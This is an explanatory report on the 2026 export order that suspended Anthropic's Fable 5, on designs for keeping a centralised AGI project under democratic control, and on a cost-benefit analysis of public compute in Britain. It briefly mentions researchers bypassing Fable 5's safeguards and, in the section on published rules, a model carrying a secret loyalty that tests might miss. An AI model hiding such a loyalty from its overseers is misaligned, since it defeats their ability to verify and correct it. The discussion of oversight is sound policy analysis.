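Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to chipmakers about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. According to the Miami Herald, the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had only ninety minutes to comply. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

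The legal basis for the licence requirement was doubtful. Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that could help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for the whole world. Commerce had also said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best argument, that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. It doubts that this is enough, because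 the rules do not treat the possibility of access to a technology as its release.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic later said that their report led to the order (MLex, 2026). Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could find the same software weaknesses. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither its evidence nor the order. Bloomberg published the letter containing the order four days later.

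Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what evidence the Commerce Department had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard and who could restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June, but their letter had no legal force. In July, after the restrictions had ended, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and that another part of Commerce had done that work.

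The courts never ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Winning would have been difficult because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency's decision as unreasonable. A challenger must instead show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

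OpenAI's case left even less to review. The national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). The company said publicly that it did not want this to become the "long-term default". After government tests, it released the model widely on 9 July. Shortly before the release, a White House official denied that anyone had given OpenAI a "green light" and said that no such permission "is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

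On paper, the official was right. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and said it authorised no compulsory licence. But companies had good reason to treat requests as instructions. Lutnick reportedly warned Sam Altman against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*), and OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

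The administration completed the testing scheme on 3 August but did not publish it or say how it would measure models, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the scheme was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained so on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing that is voluntary only in name. By its own terms, the executive order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a company that thinks officials have applied the scheme unfairly cannot sue on the basis of the order alone.

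### Would a formal programme make this power more accountable?

A formal programme would fix some of these faults. Congress would have to fund it every year and could refuse if officials did not explain themselves. The law that created it could provide for a director confirmed by the Senate and give auditors access to everything. In June 2026, by contrast, officials did not need new money, a new law or a vote.

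However, Congress could get most of these benefits by passing a law on model releases, without building or owning any AI. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. A formal programme would also remove the people best placed to object, since the public learned about the June restrictions mainly from the companies.

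Another case involving Anthropic shows how far a company separate from the government can resist it. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts. In March the federal court in northern California granted a preliminary injunction, a block that lasts until the final ruling. The other court later refused to suspend the supply-chain declaration during "an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

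Anthropic won most of its claims on 27 August. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond first. The lawsuit also forced the government to produce its reasons, a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The court noted that days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company's technology as essential to national security.

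The case supplied information, a forum and a consequence, but the final ruling took six months. The export restriction lasted less than three weeks, so a government can finish a short intervention long before a court makes a final decision on it. Inside a centralised project, there might be no case, because a director who refused to build a surveillance tool could not sue, as a company can, over government damage to its business. Unless Congress wrote equivalent protections into law, a formal programme would increase the government's power and make its use harder to see.

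### When secrecy is justified

Some technical information should stay secret. If the government had published the method for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, criminals could have tried it the same day. The executive order classifies the tests of models' hacking abilities, which is reasonable because a detailed test could show attackers what to aim for. But the government could keep the technical evidence secret and still publish which official makes the decision, how long a company has to respond and where it can appeal. It is much harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing those rules.

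Someone outside the project still has to examine its secret parts. The United States uses congressional intelligence committees for this. The Senate created its committee in 1976 and the House in 1977, after an investigation led by Senator Frank Church found that intelligence agencies had plotted assassinations, opened private letters and spied on political activists. Committee members can read classified documents, question officials in private and recommend cutting a programme's funding.

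The House and Senate intelligence committees gave Congress regular access to secrets that presidents had previously shared with a few friendly chairmen, but knowing about a programme did not always let them stop it. Both committees knew that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member, warned in 2011 that the government was interpreting the law in a way that would shock the public, but he could not say how. Most people found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended it.

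Officials can also mislead a committee that has no other source of information. Until 2006 the CIA told only a few senior members of Congress about its brutal interrogation of terrorism suspects. The Senate Intelligence Committee later spent about five years reading the agency's records and concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given it false information. During that inquiry, CIA employees searched computers that the committee's staff were using. The committee published a summary of its findings in 2014, years after the interrogations had ended.

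Even a ban on spending can fail if officials find money elsewhere. In 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but members of President Reagan's staff kept the rebels supplied, partly with profits from secret arms sales to Iran. An AGI programme could earn large sums legally by selling access to its models. Federal agencies must normally pay what they earn into the Treasury, but Congress sometimes lets them keep it. A programme with that exemption could carry on after Congress had refused to fund it.

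## Which designs could keep a programme under democratic control?

A programme's designers have to decide who votes on its main decisions, who owns the model and who may use it. These arrangements also have to last under a later government that dislikes them. Forethought objects that officials could cancel the checks on a single state project more easily than companies could stop competing. It also asks what would make the project respect those checks once it was very powerful. Designers can respond most convincingly by giving someone outside the project control of something it needs, such as money, chips or legal permission to continue.

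### Selling the model through licensed companies

Forethought suggests restricting a centralised project to training the base model and testing its safety. The project would give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would adapt these models and compete to sell them. The state would own the base model and the public could choose between companies, but every company would depend on the same project.

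For an industry with one dominant developer, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as computing power. If a state project followed the same rule and its effective compute grew fourfold a year, the companies would be about 20 months behind, or less if growth were faster. Officials would still have privileged access during that time, but the companies would keep the weights they had bought even if a later government cancelled the policy. Access over the internet is easier to withdraw, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. The disadvantage of selling weights is that spies have more places to steal them from.

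Forethought would also limit the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. US law already forbids federal agencies to spend money on unauthorised publicity or propaganda, and bars federal contractors from donating to candidates for federal office. But a project with a very capable model could write and target political messages for almost nothing, so the law would have to restrict what officials do with the model as well as what they spend.

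A ban on commercial income would keep the project dependent on Congress. Harris and Harris would accept less dependence, because they doubt that the government could pay for everything. They propose that private investors receive profits from any models the project could sell safely, while the government pays for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI. They also want federal funding that does not expire at the end of the year, and admit that this would take some power away from Congress. Congress could keep more of that power by approving long-term funding for data centres but voting on running costs every year.

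### Published rules and shared decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. A state project could do the same, and its rules could require the model to refuse to help anyone rig an election or spy on Americans illegally, even if the president orders it. Voters could then debate the rules, and companies with a copy of the model could test whether it obeyed them. But tests might miss a secret loyalty, and officials could keep another version that followed different rules. The law would therefore have to cover every copy, including those used by the armed forces, and let inspectors examine each one.

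Rules also need someone with the power to block decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers granted by Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a much larger model, use a new one internally or connect it to more systems. Decisions that might be irreversible would need a supermajority of the board. The president could halt the project without the board's approval, so stopping it would be easier than continuing it.

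Hastings-Woodhouse would appoint the AGI board under the same rules as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear-weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. If the AGI board had five members and a supermajority meant four votes, one party's members could not approve an irreversible step alone, though they could still win an ordinary vote by three to two.

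The board would be weaker if the president could dismiss its members. Hastings-Woodhouse's other model, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can make binding decisions. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without accusing him of misconduct. That year the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

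The board would also decide only whether a model was technically safe. It is meant to prevent accidents, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power out of the proposal. The board would have no authority to stop a president from using a safe model against political opponents. Congress would have to write separate rules for that. It could, for example, require officials to get a judge's approval before using the model to investigate an American, as they must for wiretaps, and require a vote in Congress before the armed forces used it in new ways.

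Harris and Harris model their design on the nuclear chain of command. They would require several people to approve major decisions independently, but don't specify how many or which decisions. They would make researchers report problems and let overseers question them directly, because they found that some companies' policy staff filter what the government hears. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a formal way to dissent, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would examine each complaint, and a representative could speak for an employee who wanted anonymity. A special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, would check how the project managed its risks.

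### An American-led partnership with allies

Foreign partners could provide a check that no president can dismiss. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a US partnership with democratic allies and leading Western companies. The US government would make the decisions and notify or consult the other partners, who would have no formal vote. They would negotiate their terms before joining and could leave if they later objected.

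The partnership would control the model. People in member countries could connect to the partnership's servers, or a licensed company or public agency in each country could receive a copy, adapt it and sell access. Inspectors would check that licence holders did not pass the copy on or make it more dangerous. Access could be tiered, as in the F-35 programme, which has three tiers of foreign partners based on how much they contributed. Partners in higher tiers receive more of the technology, can bid for more of the work and get their aircraft sooner.

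The partners would have power because they could withhold equipment and chips. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, so an American project would slow down if the Netherlands or Taiwan left. But Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk American military protection to build a rival. The partners' power would also shrink over time, because chips already installed in American data centres would keep working after a partner left. A country with its own copy of the model would be better protected than one that relied on American servers, because the United States could cut off access to them. The American order that shut down Anthropic's models also covered citizens of allied countries.

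Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and preventing misuse. It comes second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and the ranking for legitimacy seems generous when the allies cannot vote. The case on misuse is stronger, because a president would find it harder to start a secret training run if several governments had helped pay for the chips and expected to know how the project was using them.

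Belfield acknowledges that the partnership would concentrate power and says it would need strong oversight from Congress and the courts. He also argues that rising costs have already limited frontier AI to four or five companies and their partners. This reduces the loss of competition, but a single developer would still lack the checks that separate developers can place on one another.

### How CERN and Intelsat count votes

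CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, gives each of its 25 member states one vote on its governing council, although they pay very different amounts. Together they pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year, in proportion to their national incomes. Germany pays about a fifth, and the four largest contributors together pay about 60%. The council decides most questions by simple majority but needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a budget. If every country votes, nine small countries that pay less than a tenth of the total can block a budget that the other 16 support.

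The United States would probably reject these terms for AGI. In a project with the EU countries, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, it would pay nearly half the cost, because contributions would be based on national income, but would have only one of 34 votes. A European project could go ahead without the United States. Belfield cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering a €100 billion programme inspired by CERN, over five to seven years. That is at most €20 billion a year, about a fifth of what an American project would spend if it took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project.

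The members of a "CERN for AI" would own its model jointly and decide together who could use it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, accepts that this could be fairer to the rest of the world than an American national project. But unlike CERN, an AGI project would have to protect its model from spies while employing people from many countries. It would also need a treaty and a lot of public money. Companies and national projects would continue to compete with it unless governments agreed to stop them.

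Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, gave more votes to countries that used it more. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends considering Intelsat as a model alongside CERN and the Manhattan Project. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, with the president appointing three of its 15 directors. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the satellites, which COMSAT managed. Members invested money and paid for the service they used, and in return received a share of the profits and free access to the technology.

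The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, which left about 31% for the Europeans. The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but 14 kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5%, so it needed some European support even if all three non-European allies backed it. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5%. The three non-European allies could then supply it, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

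These arrangements were temporary, and the United States had accepted in advance that its influence would shrink. The members began to renegotiate the arrangements in 1969, as agreed, and from 1973 the American share could not exceed 40%. COMSAT lost its management role by 1979, and a new assembly gave each country one vote.

A country with AGI might not give up influence as the United States did with Intelsat. Intelsat was mainly a commercial service, and armed forces had their own satellites, so the United States could give up influence without weakening its defences. A government leading an AGI project would be giving up much more, and might be powerful enough to ignore its partners. But Forethought notes that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites. Those allies could use that dependence to demand firm rights at the start, instead of relying on a later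 renegotiation.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adapts the Intelsat model. A small group of democracies would found the project, with votes in proportion to their shares and 52% for the United States. Nobody outside the project could train frontier models. Forethought explains elsewhere that the United States would run the project from day to day, and allies would have real influence over only a few decisions. The allies' power would depend largely on which decisions those were. For example, the United States could decide alone to send a model to the armed forces if that needed only a simple majority, but it would need the agreement of allies with about 15% of the votes if the threshold were two-thirds.

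The plan would also divide control of the chips and the model's weights, which could stop one government from taking over the project even if that government ignored a vote. This safeguard matters because the project would have a monopoly on AGI. Forethought's paper on a single Western project describes the loss of competitors as a danger, although its international plan would use a monopoly to gain time for safety. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* proposes giving the arrangement a time limit, sharing major benefits with countries outside it and credibly assuring them that it would respect their sovereignty.

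### Letting the world buy shares

Bostrom would leave AGI development to one or more companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. The companies would own the models and sell access to them, under the laws of their home countries and their customers' countries. He thinks this arrangement could start sooner than a treaty organisation because the companies and the laws protecting shareholders already exist.

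Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy class A shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI could buy class B shares with ten. Class C shares would have 1,000 votes each, and some could go to founders. No country could own more than perhaps 20% of the company. Bostrom gives the vote numbers only as an illustration and wants control to be widely spread, but such a structure could easily concentrate it. If 90% of the shares were class A, 9% class B and 1% class C, the owners of that 1% would cast 85% of the votes.

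Bostrom argues that share ownership would still be fairer to the world than an American national project, which would exclude about 96% of humanity. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, and 0.96 for a project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. But share ownership looks less fair from inside the United States, where the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares. An American with no savings could vote in the elections that controlled a national project, but not at a shareholders' meeting. Pension funds or governments could buy shares for people who could not afford them. One reader of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on the forum LessWrong would accept the model only if regulators greatly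 reduced early shareholders' votes and made companies spend most of the investment on safety.

The home government could still stop a company from training or selling a model. Bostrom mainly wants to prevent it from seizing the company, and expects rich and powerful shareholders to resist a seizure. The government could also sign treaties promising not to nationalise the company, and the company could keep some of its data centres abroad. The most drastic suggestion is to let foreign countries switch off the data centres in the United States. If 12 countries held keys and the machines needed regular messages from at least five, any eight could shut them down by withholding their messages. Washington would find this much harder to ignore than a promise, but would be unlikely to give foreign governments such power over its most important technology. The arrangement would also do more to protect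 foreign investors than to protect American voters.

Bostrom expects that government officials might have to work inside the company if AI advanced too quickly for ordinary regulation. The company would then be less independent of the state, and the model would look more like Belfield's partnership, but with foreign shareholders.

### Comparing the designs

Nobody has run an AGI programme under any of the new designs, so most of the table's entries are judgements. "Capture" means that one leader or a small group takes control.

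| Design | Speed | Legitimacy | Outsiders' access | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, as now | Already operating | Weak, because nobody elected their leaders | Wide, unless a government stops sales | Moderate while several compete |
| National project with licensed sellers | Needs a law and a merger | Moderate at home, weak abroad | Wide, but to older models | Weak if the state can cancel the licences |
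| National project with a binding board | Slower, because major steps need approval | Stronger at home, weak abroad | Whatever the government allows | Moderate if the president cannot dismiss members |
| Belfield's partnership | Needs an agreement and a pilot | Moderate, because allies have no vote | Mostly in member countries | Moderate while allies control vital supplies |
| CERN model | Slow; needs a treaty | Strong among members | Depends on members and security rules | Strong against any one country |
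| Intelsat model | The first agreements took two years | Moderate; the largest member dominates | Members first, with benefits promised to others | Moderate, or strong if members divide control of the weights |
| Bostrom's investment model | Fast, because companies exist | Disputed, because votes follow wealth | Customers worldwide, if the home government agrees | Moderate, but rich shareholders could gain control |

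Forethought's objection applies to every design that depends on one government keeping its promises. But competition depends on policy too. A president could end it by taking the companies' chips, and Bostrom's single-company version assumes that the government would waive competition law. Still, it would be harder to abolish competition quietly than to dismiss a board member or change the terms of a licence, because companies with customers, investors and lawyers would object.

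Governments can test whether the new checks work before giving up competition between private developers. Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot, expand roughly every one to two years, and absorb private developers only if the earlier stages went well. During the pilot, Congress could see whether the president respected the board, and allies could see whether they received the access they had paid for. If either promise was broken, the private companies would still be competing.

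## How do analysts weigh the costs and benefits of public compute?

A government can assess a supercomputer with cost-benefit analysis, the method it uses for roads and hospitals. This method puts a money value on everything society would give up for a project and everything it would gain, then compares the totals. Public compute suits it better than the other forms of state involvement do, because the state buys a machine with a known price and a short life.

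Britain has published both its rules for spending decisions and its evidence for buying computers. HM Treasury's *Green Book* (2026) sets the rules that British departments must follow when they propose significant spending. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sets out its plan in the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which commits up to £2 billion by 2030. More than £1 billion of that would make the AI Research Resource, a group of public AI supercomputers, 20 times as powerful.

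### Which market failure?

Officials must first explain why businesses, households and charities cannot achieve the aim themselves. Economists usually look for a market failure, a reason a free market would produce too much or too little of something. In the evidence annex to the roadmap, DSIT (2025) names the "under-provision of public goods".

That diagnosis does not fit HM Treasury's own definition. A public good is something whose use the supplier cannot restrict, and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Unlike flood defences, computing time meets neither condition, because the owner of a supercomputer can lock people out or charge them by the hour, and an hour that one team uses is gone for everyone else. A public good could not be oversubscribed, but DSIT itself reports that an existing public cluster was oversubscribed by 350%.

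Other market failures on HM Treasury's list fit better, but they call for different remedies.

| Market failure | How it could apply to compute | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | Published research helps people who paid nothing for it | Subsidise the research, whichever machine it runs on |
| Imperfect information | Lenders cannot tell which AI start-ups will succeed | Loans or vouchers |
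| Market power | A few cloud companies charge high margins | Competition rules, or a public competitor |
| Co-ordination failure | Data centres wait for power lines and planning permission | Faster permits and grid connections |
| Public good | National security depends on secure computing | Secure machines for defence and intelligence |

Only the last row, and perhaps the third, gives the state much reason to own computing hardware. The other rows would justify public spending on computing but would not determine who should own the chips.

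### The forecast shortage

DSIT's main evidence is a forecast that Britain will run short of computing power. The consultancy McKinsey projected demand and supply to 2035 for the department, measuring both by the electrical power the computing equipment can draw, in gigawatts (GW). For business demand, it estimated how much each industry would spend on generative AI and converted that spending into gigawatts. For consumer demand, it multiplied the number of daily exchanges with chatbots by the computing each one needs. For supply, it added up the capacity of existing and announced data centres and estimated Britain's share of future investment by the five largest cloud companies.

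Britain's headline compute shortfall is up to 5 GW by 2030, based on the highest demand forecast of 8.5 GW and an expected supply of 3.3 GW. In the case McKinsey thinks most likely, demand is 6.3 GW and the shortfall is 3 GW. By 2035, the shortfall under the medium forecasts for demand and supply shrinks to 1.1 GW. If demand is low and supply is medium, Britain would have 1.1 GW to spare.

A gap in gigawatts is also a poor measure of what more computing would be worth. When computing is scarce, its price rises, so some buyers drop out and others look abroad. DSIT accepts that developers can train most models overseas, because a delay of a tenth of a second does not matter in training. The public sector accounts for only about 0.2 GW of demand in 2030, or 3% of the total, so public supercomputers would hardly affect the national gap. The forecast therefore supports quicker planning decisions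 and grid connections better than it supports public supercomputers. DSIT did base its twenty-fold target on the public sector's forecast needs, which bear directly on how large the public machines should be, but that forecast also leaves out prices.

DSIT calls the modelling preliminary and notes that more efficient models could reduce demand, or increase it by making AI more useful. Some of the annex's other figures need correcting. It puts the cost of training GPT-4 in Britain at about £9.5 billion. That figure assumes a 1 GW data centre, but elsewhere the annex estimates that such a model needs 0.01 to 0.1 GW. It also projects that British AI could consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water a year by 2035. This is many times the country's entire mains supply, so the units are probably wrong. The annex does not value the benefits of computing in money, so it contains no benefit-cost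 ratio or net present value, the two results a cost-benefit analysis is meant to produce.

### The options and the counterfactual

HM Treasury recommends comparing about five options in detail, so that ministers have a real choice. For public compute, the main options are building a cluster, renting chips from a cloud company, giving researchers vouchers to spend with any supplier, and carrying on as before. DSIT plans a mixture of the first two. It wants its own machines for training large models, which needs thousands of closely connected chips. It plans to rent machines for sudden peaks in demand and for running finished models.

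Analysts compare a proposal with a counterfactual in which existing arrangements continue, which HM Treasury calls business as usual. Conditions can still change under business as usual. Most of Britain's public research computers were due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months of July 2025, so public capacity would have shrunk without new money. Some researchers would then have rented chips out of their grants, some would have used foreign machines and some would have attempted less. HM Treasury calls work that would have gone ahead anyway deadweight, the opposite of additionality. It also warns that officials who exaggerate the dangers of business as usual will make their proposal look better than it is.

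One of DSIT's examples shows how hard additionality is to measure. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained RETFound, an AI model that detects disease from retinal scans, on 8 to 16 chips for a month. Because they lacked computing power and had to store the data securely, they shrank each image from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128. If a chip costs £2 an hour to rent, their training run would have cost at most about £23,000. Full-size images have 61 times as many pixels, so using them might have cost £1.4 million.

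RETFound already exists, so the benefit of a bigger public machine here would be the extra disease that a model trained on full-size images could detect. DSIT does not estimate that benefit.

### Discounting, NPV and BCR

Most of a cluster's costs come at the start and its benefits come later. Analysts discount later amounts, because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner. If *B*ₜ and *C*ₜ are the benefits and costs in year *t*, after removing inflation, and *r* is the discount rate, then:

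NPV = Σ (*B*ₜ − *C*ₜ) ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ

BCR = [Σ *B*ₜ ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ] ÷ [Σ *C*ₜ ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ]

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the years". Net present value (NPV) is the project's total gain or loss in today's money. The benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is the benefit from each pound of cost. A project is worth its cost if its NPV is above zero, which also means its BCR is above 1.

For many years Britain used a discount rate of 3.5%, calculated as *r* = *δ* + *μg* + *L*. *δ* is impatience (0.5%), *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person (2%) and *L* allows for catastrophes (1%). *μ* (set at 1) reflects the idea that an extra pound matters less to richer people. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) concluded that 2% growth was too optimistic and recommended a rate of 3%, made up of 2% for a risk-free project and 1% for ordinary project risk. The government adopted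 3% as its headline rate in the November 2026 Budget, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

The change matters most for projects that last for decades. A benefit of £1,000 in 30 years was worth £356 under the old rate and is worth £412 under the new one. For a benefit in five years, about the useful life of an AI chip, the figure rises only from £842 to £863.

### An invented example

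Suppose a government spends £250 million on 5,000 AI chips and the building, cooling and network they need. (The figures in this example are invented, but the price is plausible. DSIT puts one Nvidia H100 chip at up to £36,000, which would leave at least £14,000 per chip for everything else.) The cluster costs £40 million a year to run and is worthless after five years. The chips are busy 80% of the time, so together they work about 35 million hours a year. Analysts value each of these chip-hours at £2, the price of renting a similar chip for an hour.

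At the old rate of 3.5%, £1 a year for five years is worth £4.515 today. The totals are:

- **Benefits:** 35.04 million × £2 × 4.515 = £316 million
- **Costs:** £250 million + (£40 million × 4.515) = £431 million
- **NPV:** £316 million − £431 million = −£114 million, after rounding
- **BCR:** £316 million ÷ £431 million = 0.73

This assumes that an hour on the same chip is still worth £2 in the fifth year, which is unlikely if newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Suppose the rental price falls by 30% a year.

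| Year | Price per chip-hour | Value of the year's output | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.00 | £70 million | £40 million |
| 2 | £1.40 | £49 million | £40 million |
| 3 | £0.98 | £34 million | £40 million |
| 4 | £0.69 | £24 million | £40 million |
| 5 | £0.48 | £17 million | £40 million |

Discounted benefits are now £180 million, and the benefit-cost ratio is 0.42. To break even, the computing would have to be worth 2.4 times as much to society as its rental value. A price that falls this fast reduces later benefits as much as a 48% discount rate would, so obsolescence matters far more here than the discount rate the Treasury chooses.

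The 30% figure is a little pessimistic if new chips improve only as fast as Berg and Ho assumed, with computing per dollar rising 30% a year. The rental value of an old chip would then fall by about 23% a year, giving a benefit-cost ratio of 0.47. A chip shortage could also hold rental prices up for a time.

From the third year, the cluster costs more to run than its output is worth. Shutting it after two years would cut the government's loss from £251 million to £212 million, if that avoided the later running costs. But it would also lower the benefit-cost ratio (BCR) from 0.42 to 0.35, so an official who ranked the two plans by BCR would keep the cluster running and lose another £39 million.

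Another weakness of the ratio is that it depends on how analysts count subsidies. A subsidy is a cost to taxpayers and an equal gain to whoever receives it, and HM Treasury lets analysts count it on both sides or leave it out. Adding a £200 million subsidy to both sides of the first calculation raises the BCR from 0.73 to 0.82 without changing the NPV. People who responded to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) complained that officials relied too heavily on BCRs, and the Treasury now tells officials not to choose projects by BCR alone.

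### Testing the result

Analysts change one assumption at a time to see which ones affect the result. HM Treasury also requires them to correct for optimism bias, the tendency of planners to expect lower costs, earlier completion and larger benefits than they get.

| Change to the example | BCR if the price stays at £2 | BCR if the price falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Chips busy 100% of the time | 0.92 | 0.52 |
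| Chips busy 40% of the time | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Purchase costs 20% more | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Cluster opens a year late | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Discount rate of 3% | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Low use is very damaging because an idle chip ages as fast as a busy one and most of its cost is already spent. The table assumes that running costs stay the same, although idle chips would save some electricity. A delay hardly matters if prices are steady, but if they are falling, a year's delay after the chips have arrived removes about a third of the benefits.

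A switching value is how far a single assumption would have to change to reverse the conclusion. With a steady price, the cluster would break even if a chip-hour were worth £2.72, or if the purchase cost £136 million instead of £250 million. Higher use alone could not make it break even, because the chips would have to be busy 109% of the time. With a falling price, the compute would be worth slightly less than its running costs over five years, even if the chips were free.

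Carbon emissions add little to the cost of this cluster. DSIT assumes that each high-end chip draws about one kilowatt, so 5,000 of them would use some 44 million kilowatt-hours a year, excluding cooling. If Britain's grid meets its 2030 target, generating that electricity would emit about 2,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At roughly £280 a tonne, close to the value British officials use, the damage would be about £0.6 million a year. It would be several times higher on a dirtier grid. For all AI computing in Britain, DSIT estimates emissions of between 34 and 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9 to 3.4% of the national total.

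### Build or rent?

The government could rent the same 35 million chip-hours a year from a cloud company instead.

| Way of getting the computing | Cost if the price stays at £2 | Cost if the price falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Build the cluster | £431 million | £431 million |
| Rent at the current price each year | £316 million | £180 million |
| Rent at the current price, but use only half as much | £158 million | £90 million |

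Renting is cheaper in every case. It also leaves the cloud company with the risks that chips will become obsolete or go unused. A government that signed a five-year contract at a fixed £2 an hour would take back the risk of obsolescence and pay £316 million even if prices collapsed.

If prices fall and the computing is worth 2.4 times its rental value, the break-even multiple, building the cluster would only recover its cost. Renting the same hours would produce the same £431 million of benefits for £180 million, a gain of £251 million. Evidence that research computing is very valuable is therefore a reason to provide more of it, but not a reason to build a cluster rather than rent.

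The government needs separate reasons to own computers rather than rent them, and there are several. Renting may cost much more than £2 an hour. Building is cheaper if the rental price holds steady above £2.72 an hour, or if it starts above £4.80 and falls by 30% a year. DSIT calls commercial cloud prices "prohibitively high" and says the largest providers charge higher margins, but the annex gives no rental price to compare with the cost of the government's own machines. Cloud companies may also be unable to supply thousands of closely connected chips at once, or to hold patients' records securely.

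Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. HM Treasury normally appraises new buildings over 60 years and most other projects over 10. If the building and grid connection in the example were still worth £60 million after five years, the NPV would improve by £51 million, which would narrow the gap with renting but not close it.

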